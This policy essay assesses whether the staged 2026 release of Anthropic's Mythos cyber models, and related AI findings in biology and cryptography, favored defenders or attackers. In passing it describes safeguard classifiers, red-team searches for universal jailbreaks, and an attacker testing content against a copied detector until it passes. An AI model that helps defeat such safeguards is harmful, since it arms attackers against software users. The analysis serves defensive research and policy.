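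The explanation is believable but weakly supported, since the Washington Sun relied on three anonymous sources. The explanation also concerns AI-found flaws in general, and by November many organizations were using many different models to search for flaws, so it would be unfair to attribute the outages to Glasswing. The wider concern that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime is better supported, as former security officials gave that warning in DiMolfetta (2026), *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*.

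An assessor should report an outage caused by a bad patch separately from misuse, but the outage can also affect misuse indirectly. A bank that has lost a day's business to a faulty update may test the next one for longer, which gives attackers more time to exploit its unpatched systems.

### A competition that rewarded patches

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had already combined finding and fixing in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The challenge asked teams to build systems that could find flaws in open-source software and repair them without human help. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them, or 80 percent. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws.

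Comparing that 80 percent with the 12 percent on Anthropic's dashboard would be misleading. A patch in the contest had to pass the organizers' tests, while a patch on the dashboard has to satisfy a busy maintainer who will be responsible for the code for years. The organizers also knew which flaws they had planted, so they could tell how many the systems missed, whereas nobody knows how many flaws remain in Firefox.

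The release form also differed. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open source, so any maintainer could use them without applying to a company. Attackers could use them as well, but the systems relied largely on commercial language models, whose developers could still watch for abuse and refuse requests. DARPA therefore made the surrounding tools open but not the most capable component. This division seems good where the tools mostly help people check and repair flaws, but it doesn't help maintainers who can't afford to run the models or don't have time to review the patches.

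### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic widened access to its Mythos-class models over the rest of 2026, mostly by changing what users could do with them.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic released | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Launch partners and over 40 other organizations |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
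| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, with the cyber safeguards lifted |
| August 21 | Mythos 5 within Claude Security | Business customers, who receive only its findings and suggested fixes |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | The public, with safeguards |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Organizations that Anthropic approves for cybersecurity or biomedical work |

Fable 5 was the first model of this class that the public could use. Anthropic built it from the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also flag some harmless requests. Overall, they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

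On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it judged its own to be ready. Outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test, and Anthropic conceded that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

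The general release came nine weeks after Glasswing began, well short of the 168 days (24 weeks) that came out best in Landolt and colleagues' model. But if the classifiers work, Fable 5 gave attackers little of the hacking ability that the defenders' head start was meant to keep from them. So whether the release favored defense depends mainly on how well the classifiers resist attack.

The August release added an option for defenders who can't get direct access to Mythos. Customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but they can't give it other instructions, such as asking for a working attack. A person must approve each patch. This could help many companies that would never pass vetting. But the option depends on customers scanning only code they own, because a list of unpatched flaws in someone else's program would be valuable to an attacker.

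By November, the split had become Anthropic's normal way of releasing its most capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations can apply for access to Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (word fragments a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens, 68 percent less than Mythos Preview, so price is less of an obstacle for small defenders that pass the checks.

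## What the Glasswing evidence shows about attackers and defenders

Counts of flaws found and fixed can't show whether attackers did less damage. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, Queen Mary University of London, 2026) examined both defenders and attackers by comparing firms that had Claude Mythos Preview with firms that did not. It is the most direct test so far of whether a particular release favored defense. Mosk found that firms with access disclosed more than twice as many vulnerabilities and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the disclosed flaws, but about the same number.

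### How the comparison works

The firms with access were Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May 2026. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic chose its partners, so they could differ from other firms in ways that affect the results. But the rule that excluded Chinese firms was older than the model. Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models in September 2025, seven months before the launch, so no Chinese firm could join, however good or bad its security was.

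Mosk counted the vulnerabilities that each firm disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch, and compared the proportional change among Glasswing partners with that among Chinese firms. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. The partners' disclosures doubled, but if the Chinese firms' had doubled too, Mosk would have attributed none of the partners' increase to access.

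Nobody can observe what would have happened without Glasswing, but Mosk made several checks. The groups did not diverge significantly before the partners got the model, and Mosk found no effect when testing a pretend launch date one year earlier. The increase also remained large when Mosk left out any one partner.

Chinese law also complicates the comparison, because it requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. If the authorities had begun to hold back disclosures in April 2026, the partners would have looked better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws per month after the launch, up from 46 before it, and the share that independent organizations published without needing the vendor's cooperation hardly changed. This check can't detect flaws that never reached a public database.

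Mosk also used two other comparison groups. One was Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, but the nine in the sample disclosed only ten vulnerabilities over the year, so adding them made no difference. The other was 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. These are much more like the partners, but Mosk used them only until May because some may have joined the program when Anthropic expanded it in June. Oracle, for example, disclosed about 28 vulnerabilities a month before the launch and about 720 a month from June to September, and Anthropic has not said whether Oracle had access.

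### How much more the partners found

The partners' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to those of Chinese firms, or 36 more per firm each month on a starting average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150 percent. The partners also disclosed about twice as many flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so the model was also finding errors that are harder for AI to find.

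The partners do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving a public identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

Mythos Preview's share of this increase is less certain. Relative to the 26 large firms, the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40 percent, although that comparison covers just two months of access. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months and grew later. Some of the later growth was probably a delayed effect of Mythos Preview, since firms often publish a flaw only once they have a fix. But Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the public in June, and Chinese firms could not use that model or its American rivals, so by the summer the comparison partly measured access to American AI in general.

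One of Mosk's robustness tests supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Chinese firms couldn't use either, came out in February. When Mosk adjusted for its release, the increase associated with Mythos Preview fell from about 120 percent to about 63 percent. That may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and the test counts that month's increase as an effect of Opus. The result also depends on how firms are weighted. When firms with many vulnerabilities count for more, disclosures still nearly tripled after the same adjustment.

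The best evidence that access mattered comes from the partners' own security teams. Before getting access, the average partner published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterward it published 32. But that rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, even though independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview. Public AI tools or the publicity around Glasswing may have brought in some of those reports.

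### Quick fixes and a long backlog

Mosk checked whether the extra discoveries slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports a flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. Relative to other vendors, partners did not take longer to fix these flaws than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still shipped fixes for the partners' vulnerabilities after a median of one day.

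This seems to conflict with Anthropic's dashboard, which showed that maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported open-source flaws by November. The difference arises partly because Mosk's measures cover only disclosed flaws, and the Zero Day Initiative publishes once a fix exists. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports, fixes 50 of them after 60 days and never fixes the rest. Its average time to fix would be 60 days, but a dashboard that counts every report would show only half of them fixed.

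The partners may also have such a queue. Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, while Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Mosk concludes that the capacity to fix flaws may be the limit for those not yet public.

The other part of the explanation is that open-source projects rely on volunteers. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a decade of public vulnerability records and also found steady repair times alongside a backlog. The median time to fix a flaw reported through coordinated disclosure has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, but maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk.

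*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes measuring open-source security work by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, instead of suspected flaws per dollar. By that measure, an AI system that sends 20 reports with good patches could be more useful than one that sends 200 reports without them.

Mosk's data show possible signs of the same problem. The Linux Foundation, the partner most closely tied to open-source projects, disclosed about 9 vulnerabilities a month before the launch, 13 in April and May, and between 9 and 10 from June to September. Over the same periods, Google's figure rose from 70 to 267 and then 671. One organization is weak evidence, but access to the model clearly did not produce a lasting surge in disclosures at every partner.

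Neither set of figures shows when users installed the fixes. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days. If a partner discloses a flaw and a hospital takes three months to install the update, the disclosure may make the hospital less safe during those months.

### Did attackers use the extra disclosures?

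Mosk used two catalogs of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and one from VulnCheck. A flaw counts as a zero-day if the first evidence of an attack dates from the day of disclosure or earlier. The table gives changes in percentage points, with the partners' pre-launch average in brackets.

| Outcome for the partners | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large firms |
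|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | −0.92 (from 1.42%) | −0.61 (from 1.64%), not significant |
| Share exploited within three months | −0.78 (from 1.73%), not significant | −1.24 (from 1.89%) |
| Share that were zero-days | −0.85 (from 1.20%) | −0.87 (from 1.42%) |
| Number exploited within three months | Not reported | No significant change |

All the estimated shares fell, mostly because attackers were exploiting fewer of the flaws before disclosure. But a share can fall without anyone being safer, as an example with invented numbers shows.

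| | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After access | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% |

Two different situations could produce the same public record of 14 exploited flaws. In the first, attackers would have exploited those 14 with or without the new model, and defenders found another 1,000 that nobody was about to attack, so customers are no safer for now. In the second, attackers were getting better and would have exploited 28 flaws, but defenders fixed half of them first, so customers are much safer.

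To distinguish these possibilities, Mosk used the 26 large firms to estimate how many flaws attackers would have exploited without Glasswing. If attacks had increased on those firms and stayed flat for the partners, that would have suggested that Glasswing protected the partners. Mosk found no significant difference between the two groups. Both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk therefore attributes the lower share of exploited flaws to the partners disclosing more flaws that attackers weren't using, and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established."

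Arithmetic supports this reading. In the comparison with large firms, the partners' disclosures had risen by about two thirds by May. If the number exploited had stayed the same, the increase alone would have cut the share exploited from 1.89 percent to about 1.13 percent, or by 0.76 percentage points. The estimated fall of 1.24 points is larger, but the difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

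The fall in the share of zero-days is even less informative. Firms often learn of a zero-day because somebody detects an attack. A flaw that a model finds by reading code is usually discovered without anyone detecting an attack, so adding thousands of such flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. If the partners were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall too, but it has not yet.

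Such a fall would take time to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. It would also be hard to notice, because the partners have only about four such zero-days a month. At that rate one would expect 24 in six months, give or take about five by chance, and a true fall of a quarter would only lower that to 18.

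Publishing so many flaws gave attackers more material, but they did not visibly use it. The added flaws looked about as dangerous as the earlier ones, since the likelihood of exploitation predicted by EPSS, a public scoring system, hardly changed on average. Public code demonstrating how to exploit the partners' flaws also increased, roughly in line with disclosures in the comparison with large firms. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer the best return.

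Too few attacks are known to give much confidence in this result. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range for the change in the number of flaws exploited within three months, from a 68 percent fall to a 38 percent rise. For flaws first exploited after disclosure, which would most directly show harm from publishing, the range extends to almost three times as many. The counts also cover only flaws published by the end of May.

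The comparison with Chinese firms covers more months but includes few known attacks on their products. During the year around the launch, only eight vulnerabilities in Chinese products had a known attack within three months of publication, compared with 59 in the partners' products. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also arrives late. For vulnerabilities published before the launch, the median delay between publication and evidence of an attack was 175 days for Chinese products and zero days for the partners' products.

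### Exploitation across all software

Attacks on software as a whole increased in 2026, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited about 18 vulnerabilities a month, up from 10.5 in 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports totals of 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

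Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, while flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure rose from roughly 2.5 to 7 a month. Google attributes most of the growth to attackers rapidly turning disclosed flaws into working attacks, and thinks AI tools may be helping them. In one case, an AI system called Hacktron autonomously found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. A group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

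These trends do not contradict Mosk, because Google counted attacks on every vendor's products through August, while Mosk counted only flaws that the partners and similar firms had published by May. August had the most zero-days of any month, with 22. One month does not establish a trend, but it is a good reason to repeat Mosk's analysis with later data before concluding that attackers did not respond.

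Industry-wide figures also show that a fall in the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited is a poor sign of protection. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, reports that disclosures grew by 105 percent in a year and CISA's catalog of exploited flaws by 37 percent. Known exploited flaws therefore fell by about a third relative to disclosures across the whole industry, including at firms that never had Mythos Preview. This ratio is only rough because the catalog can add flaws disclosed in earlier years.

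Researchers disagree somewhat about whether attackers are getting faster. In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 found that attackers took an average of three days after disclosure to exploit the serious flaws they used, and that 71 percent of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). But Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, even though disclosures more than doubled. Rosendahl found that 29 percent of the exploited flaws disclosed in 2026 entered CISA's catalog on the day of publication, only two percentage points more than in 2025. Attackers were already fast before Mythos Preview, and the clearest change is in how many flaws they use.

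Attackers' use of AI still seems limited. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked, and its head of intelligence said that an explosion in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized." The 8 percent figure may be too low, because victims can't always tell whether an attacker used AI.

Google and Cisco (Rosendahl's employer) are Glasswing partners, and Rapid7 is one of Mosk's 26 comparison firms. All three companies sell security products. Their figures are still useful because they are broadly consistent but don't all support the same conclusion about AI.

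### Outside researchers and excluded firms

Large software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who find flaws in their code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers whom public records credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024, and compared them according to whose code they had worked on. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code than the comparison implied, and about two and a half times as many as implied in other non-Chinese firms' code. The researchers were no less likely to be active in a given month, so they seem to have switched targets rather than stopped looking.

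The 57 percent figure is the decline for earlier specialists relative to researchers who had worked elsewhere. Total outside reports to the partners tripled, mostly because of people without a credited find in 2024. The decline is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw every two years in the partners' code for the 981 people who had done most of their work there. Part of it may continue a decline that was already under way in 2025.

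If the shift is real, Glasswing indirectly helped some firms it left out, because experienced researchers spent more time on their code. The shift would also make Mosk's main estimate slightly too low, because the program would have caused some of the extra disclosures at Chinese firms.

The excluded firms still fell behind. After the launch, all Chinese firms together disclosed 193 vulnerabilities a month, up from 157, while the partners' average roughly quadrupled. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, except that a private company imposed it. The effects also extend beyond China. Many of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which attackers assemble into large networks of infected devices. People in other countries could own one of these devices or be attacked through such a network.

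The comparison of offense and defense should include the harm to users of the excluded firms' products, which the partners' results leave out. This doesn't show that Anthropic should have admitted Chinese firms. Those firms would have had to report flaws in their own products to the Chinese government within two days, possibly long before a fix was ready, and giving the model to more recipients would have made a leak more likely.

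The capability gap may already be closing. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model released in June, scored 21.4 on a test of exploit development, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview. According to Lbath and colleagues, its successor GLM 5.3, released in August with open weights, came close to Mythos Preview on a benchmark of flaws in browser engines. Doing well on a benchmark isn't the same as finding flaws in unfamiliar software, but on that task the partners' head start over anyone who could run a large open model lasted about four months.

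### What this supports about restricted access

The restricted release of Mythos Preview probably favored defense, compared with withholding the model from everyone. It helped large vendors find and fix many more serious flaws, and the available data show no resulting rise in attacks on their products. This conclusion is based more on the flaws removed than on any measured fall in harm. It is strongest for the 13 firms Mosk studied, because Anthropic did not name most of the later recipients and their results are harder to separate from the effects of other changes over the summer.

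The study can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model publicly in April. Attackers did not have Mythos Preview, whether they were targeting Microsoft or Huawei. A public release would have given it to attackers targeting either group of firms, as well as to the 26 large firms, independent researchers and any Chinese defenders who could get around Anthropic's terms. Even a perfect comparison between the two groups would therefore have canceled out much of the effect of attackers having the model, which is the effect that matters most. Landolt and colleagues' model predicts that attackers would have gained more from equal access, but Mosk's data do not test this.

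Open-weight models may provide a better test. If attackers can now use something close to Mythos Preview, a rise in zero-days over the next year, especially in software that the partners had not searched, would be evidence that wide access helps offense. But that evidence would apply to a release that came after the partners had spent several months repairing their code, not to the one Anthropic decided against in April.

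## Dual-use spillover between defense and offense

Mosk's study measured attacks on the software of a few large companies, but Mythos Preview can do much more than find software flaws. A developer who releases a model for one purpose also releases its other abilities, and people can learn from the release itself. Dual-use spillover occurs when a tool or finding meant for one side also benefits the other side or a different domain. It can change a verdict in four ways: attackers may learn from a defense, scientists may find an unplanned protective use, a general model may improve in several domains at once, and rivals may learn what is possible and build it themselves.

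### Defenses that attackers can copy

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term transferability for how easily people can turn defensive knowledge into a better attack, or the reverse. Grover's fake-news detector is a small documented case. Its developers used it to filter out the fake articles that were easy to detect, and a propagandist with a copy could do the same. If the detector catches 95 percent of fake articles, the propagandist has to generate about 20 for each one that passes, which costs almost nothing. The detector would therefore catch 95 percent only from people who can't test their articles on it first.

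A useful test of a defense is whether it would still work if the attacker had a copy. A software patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, but it passes the test because it still protects every computer that has it installed. A detector that misses one article in 20 fails because an attacker with a copy can check articles against it until one gets through.

Running the detector as a service helps somewhat, because the operator may notice someone submitting hundreds of versions of one article. The same reasoning supports keeping the new DNA screening checks private.

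### A protective use for Evo 2

Arc Institute released Evo 2 for general biology. About seventeen months later, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, used it to detect genes for antimicrobial resistance, which lets bacteria survive the drugs meant to kill them. They aimed to find these genes in DNA from samples that contain many species. A public health laboratory might use such a tool to monitor wastewater.

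They left Evo 2 unchanged and trained small classifiers on the numbers it computes internally as it processes a sequence. The data came from bacteria in chicken guts and on human skin. They paired each resistance gene with another gene from the same genome, usually of similar length and composition, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing the species. The better classifier scored a random resistance gene above a random other gene 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simpler one did so 88.8 percent of the time, and did about as well on short simulated fragments containing typical sequencing errors.

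The project came out of a hackathon, and these scores overstate how well the tool would work in practice. Suppose it catches 92 percent of resistance genes and wrongly flags 8 percent of the others, which roughly fits its results on a test with equal numbers of each. In a sample of 10,000 genes that includes 100 resistance genes, it would find 92 of them and raise 792 false alarms. Guntoro and colleagues reasonably propose it as a fast first check before more careful analysis. Laboratories can already compare sequences with databases of known resistance genes, so the tool adds less than a reader might infer from its scores.

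Still, this use counts in favor of releasing Evo 2's weights, because a service that returned only predictions or finished sequences would not have given the researchers the internal numbers they needed. But Arc's exclusion of human viruses probably makes Evo 2 a poor basis for a tool to detect them.

An assessor in February 2025 could hardly have listed this use, or every harmful one. The unknown uses may not cancel out. Most people who download a genome model have good intentions, but one harmful use could do more damage than many helpful ones prevent.

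### One model in several domains

Mythos Preview's general coding and reasoning abilities proved useful in cryptography as well as software security. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its researchers used the model to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

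These findings probably helped defenders. HAWK was only a candidate for a new standard, so cryptographers could drop it before anyone depended on it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI became good at this work at an almost ideal time, because the world is already replacing older public-key encryption with new methods.

A weakness in encryption that people already use is much more dangerous. Replacing the encryption can take years, so the weakness is more like the one Blaze described in master-key locks than a flaw in a web browser. New encryption also protects only new messages, so an attacker who has stored old ones may still be able to read them.

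The same model can favor defense when researchers use it to test proposed standards and offense when attackers use it on deployed ones. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners to repair software, but presumably any of them could have used the model on ciphers.

Biology raises a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These were general-purpose models, which most people use for unrelated purposes.

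### What rivals learn from an announcement

Other developers also learn from a release that a capability is possible and worth having. In September 2026, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI would probably have developed this capability anyway, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic's announcement prompted it to do so.

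Quantum computing provides better evidence, though the case involved a research result rather than an AI model. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) describes finding a way for future quantum computers to attack elliptic curve cryptography, a common kind of encryption, with a tenth of the resources. Publishing the method might have helped attackers more than defenders, so in March 2026 Gidney and colleagues at Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that a result exists without learning how it works. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the aim was to warn people without giving "a roadmap for bad actors."

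The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out a similar method from papers the Google team had already published. His version was slightly better on one measure of the resources it needs. (Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, says the secret lasted only a few days, but the two-month figure comes from Gidney, who was involved and gives dates.) The announcement also prompted others to set up a public challenge on the same problem.

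Gidney gives three reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem, knowing that a solution exists can make it easier to find, and a criminal or hostile government learns whom to coerce. Gidney now thinks the team should have published the method.

That conclusion is reasonable for an attack that needs a quantum computer nobody has built yet, but less convincing for one that somebody could carry out today. The value of secrecy also depends on how long the defense takes. Two months of secrecy might be enough to patch a browser, but that is only about 6 percent of a three-year program to replace an organization's encryption.

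### The cryptography statement of December 5, 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice a few months later. On December 5, they disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

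The US government had known for much longer. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their work on the relevant mathematics was going faster than expected. By this account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

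The public learned about the findings in pieces. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen them. On November 30, Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, inferred from the membership of a new group set up to review such results that it expected results about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency mentioned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (ISSSource's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026)).

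The joint statement gave defenders useful information, but most of it could help an attacker too.

| What the companies disclosed | How it helps defenders | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics | They know that patching the software won't be enough | Where to look |
| The US post-quantum standards are not affected | They know it is safe to switch | Which systems to ignore |
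| Two companies found weaknesses separately | The warning is more credible | Leading AI models can find such weaknesses, and two companies know how |
| Both will move their own systems by mid-2027 | They have an example to follow | Roughly how long the companies' older systems will stay in use |

Even so, the announcement probably favored defense compared with silence. Replacing encryption is slow, so an early warning is valuable, and the replacement already exists. Unlike a programmer repairing a software flaw, defenders can switch to it without knowing what is wrong with the old system. Publishing the methods would therefore have given attackers much more than it gave defenders.

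But the secrecy also caused problems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that outsiders could not tell which standards were affected, or whether the weaknesses were slight or broke them completely. An organization with hundreds of systems would want those details to decide which to replace first. Without them, people spread rumors that banks would soon be vulnerable, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the joint statement as partly an attempt to calm the confusion from earlier in the week.

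Unlike Google, the companies offered no proof that outsiders could check. Other researchers showed that the first version of Google's proof could also "prove" false claims, and Google had to correct it. It might be more practical for the new review group to examine the results in confidence and publish a judgment of how serious they are.

Nobody knows how long this secret will last. If someone matched the work in two months, as Schrottenloher did with Google's, they would finish in early February 2027, when the companies might still need almost five more months to finish work on their own systems. Other organizations may need much longer. But Schrottenloher could build on the Google team's earlier papers, and an attacker may have nothing comparable to start from.

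VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. In the joint statement, the companies defended continued testing, citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that testing makes cryptography stronger.

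Two separate discoveries within months suggest that others could follow. But both came from companies with some of the strongest models in the world, so they don't show that a criminal group could make a similar discovery. Goldwasser's argument is also stronger for the new standards than for the old ones, because people need to know whether the new standards are sound but already have enough reason to replace the old ones. Better attacks on the old standards would now add little for defenders but would be valuable to a thief.

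### Separating functions and removing knowledge

A developer can try to limit spillover by controlling who can use each of a model's functions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving dual-use outputs only to verified users. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something like this for cybersecurity, and both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

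Separating defensive from offensive functions fails when one output serves both sides. For example, a list of unpatched flaws that Mythos 5 finds for a customer is also useful to anyone who steals it. A filter that blocks work on breaking ciphers may also block a cryptographer who is testing a new standard. The developer can enforce the separation only while it runs the model itself, so this approach does little for open-weight models.

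A more ambitious idea is to make dangerous knowledge removable. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research by AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, that aims to limit access to dual-use capabilities precisely while keeping them available to trusted users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one model could approximate several models, each trained without a different category of dangerous data. The researchers call the work preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

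If this works for larger models, it would avoid one drawback of leaving the data out, as Arc did with Evo 2. A developer could give vaccine researchers the full model and everyone else the reduced one. But if the developer published the full weights, it could no longer control who used the dangerous part.

Removal also seems better suited to specialized facts than to general skills. Somebody who knows no virology can't easily work it out from scratch, but a model that is good at programming may find software flaws without much specialized security knowledge. Removing the programming ability would make the model useless to most customers. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question about this method on the forum LessWrong, suggests that future models might be able to rediscover what their developers removed. Removal would then delay the danger,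 and its value would depend on what defenders did with the time.

### Releasing the defense first

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could give a release a "defensive bias" by putting extra effort into defensive tools and guidance, then publishing those more widely than the rest. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for urgent work on cyber defenses. The signatories warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their hope that defenders could use this period to fix weaknesses built up over years.

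Post-quantum cryptography is close to the ideal case. Cryptographers published the new standards before the companies announced weaknesses in the old ones, and studying the new standards doesn't teach an attacker how to break the old ones. Most defenses come later, as vaccines do, or reveal more to attackers, as patches do.

Even a good defense fails if people don't adopt it. In December, the NSA was still urging operators to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wanted them to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly. Such preparation seems especially worthwhile because it helps against weaknesses that nobody has found yet and gives attackers almost no information.

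### Does spillover defeat a single-release verdict?

Judging a release makes sense even if it can have effects in domains that nobody considered. A verdict that it favors defense against browser attacks can still be true if the same model helps somebody attack a cipher, but it becomes misleading if the developer shortens it to "the release favors defense."

The original verdict should include some spillover because it concerns the same threat, even though it is hard to estimate. If attackers copy a detector, the estimate of expected harm should include their higher chance of success. If an announcement prompts a rival to publish an equally capable model six months sooner, the harm from those six months counts as an effect of the announcement.

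Bengio and colleagues treat cyberattacks separately from biological and chemical risks, and describe AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a model may excel at one difficult task and fail at another that seems easier. An assessor therefore can't infer a model's effect on biology from its effect on software, and must judge each domain separately.

Verdicts about separate kinds of harm are hard to combine into an overall verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cuts the expected damage from software attacks by $2 billion a year but also raises the annual probability of a pandemic that would do $10 trillion in damage. If the probability rises by 0.01 percentage points, the added expected damage is $1 billion a year and the release favors defense overall. If it rises by 0.03 points, the added damage is $3 billion and the release favors offense. No existing test could distinguish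 those two increases, so the overall verdict is unknown even though the verdict for software may be well supported.

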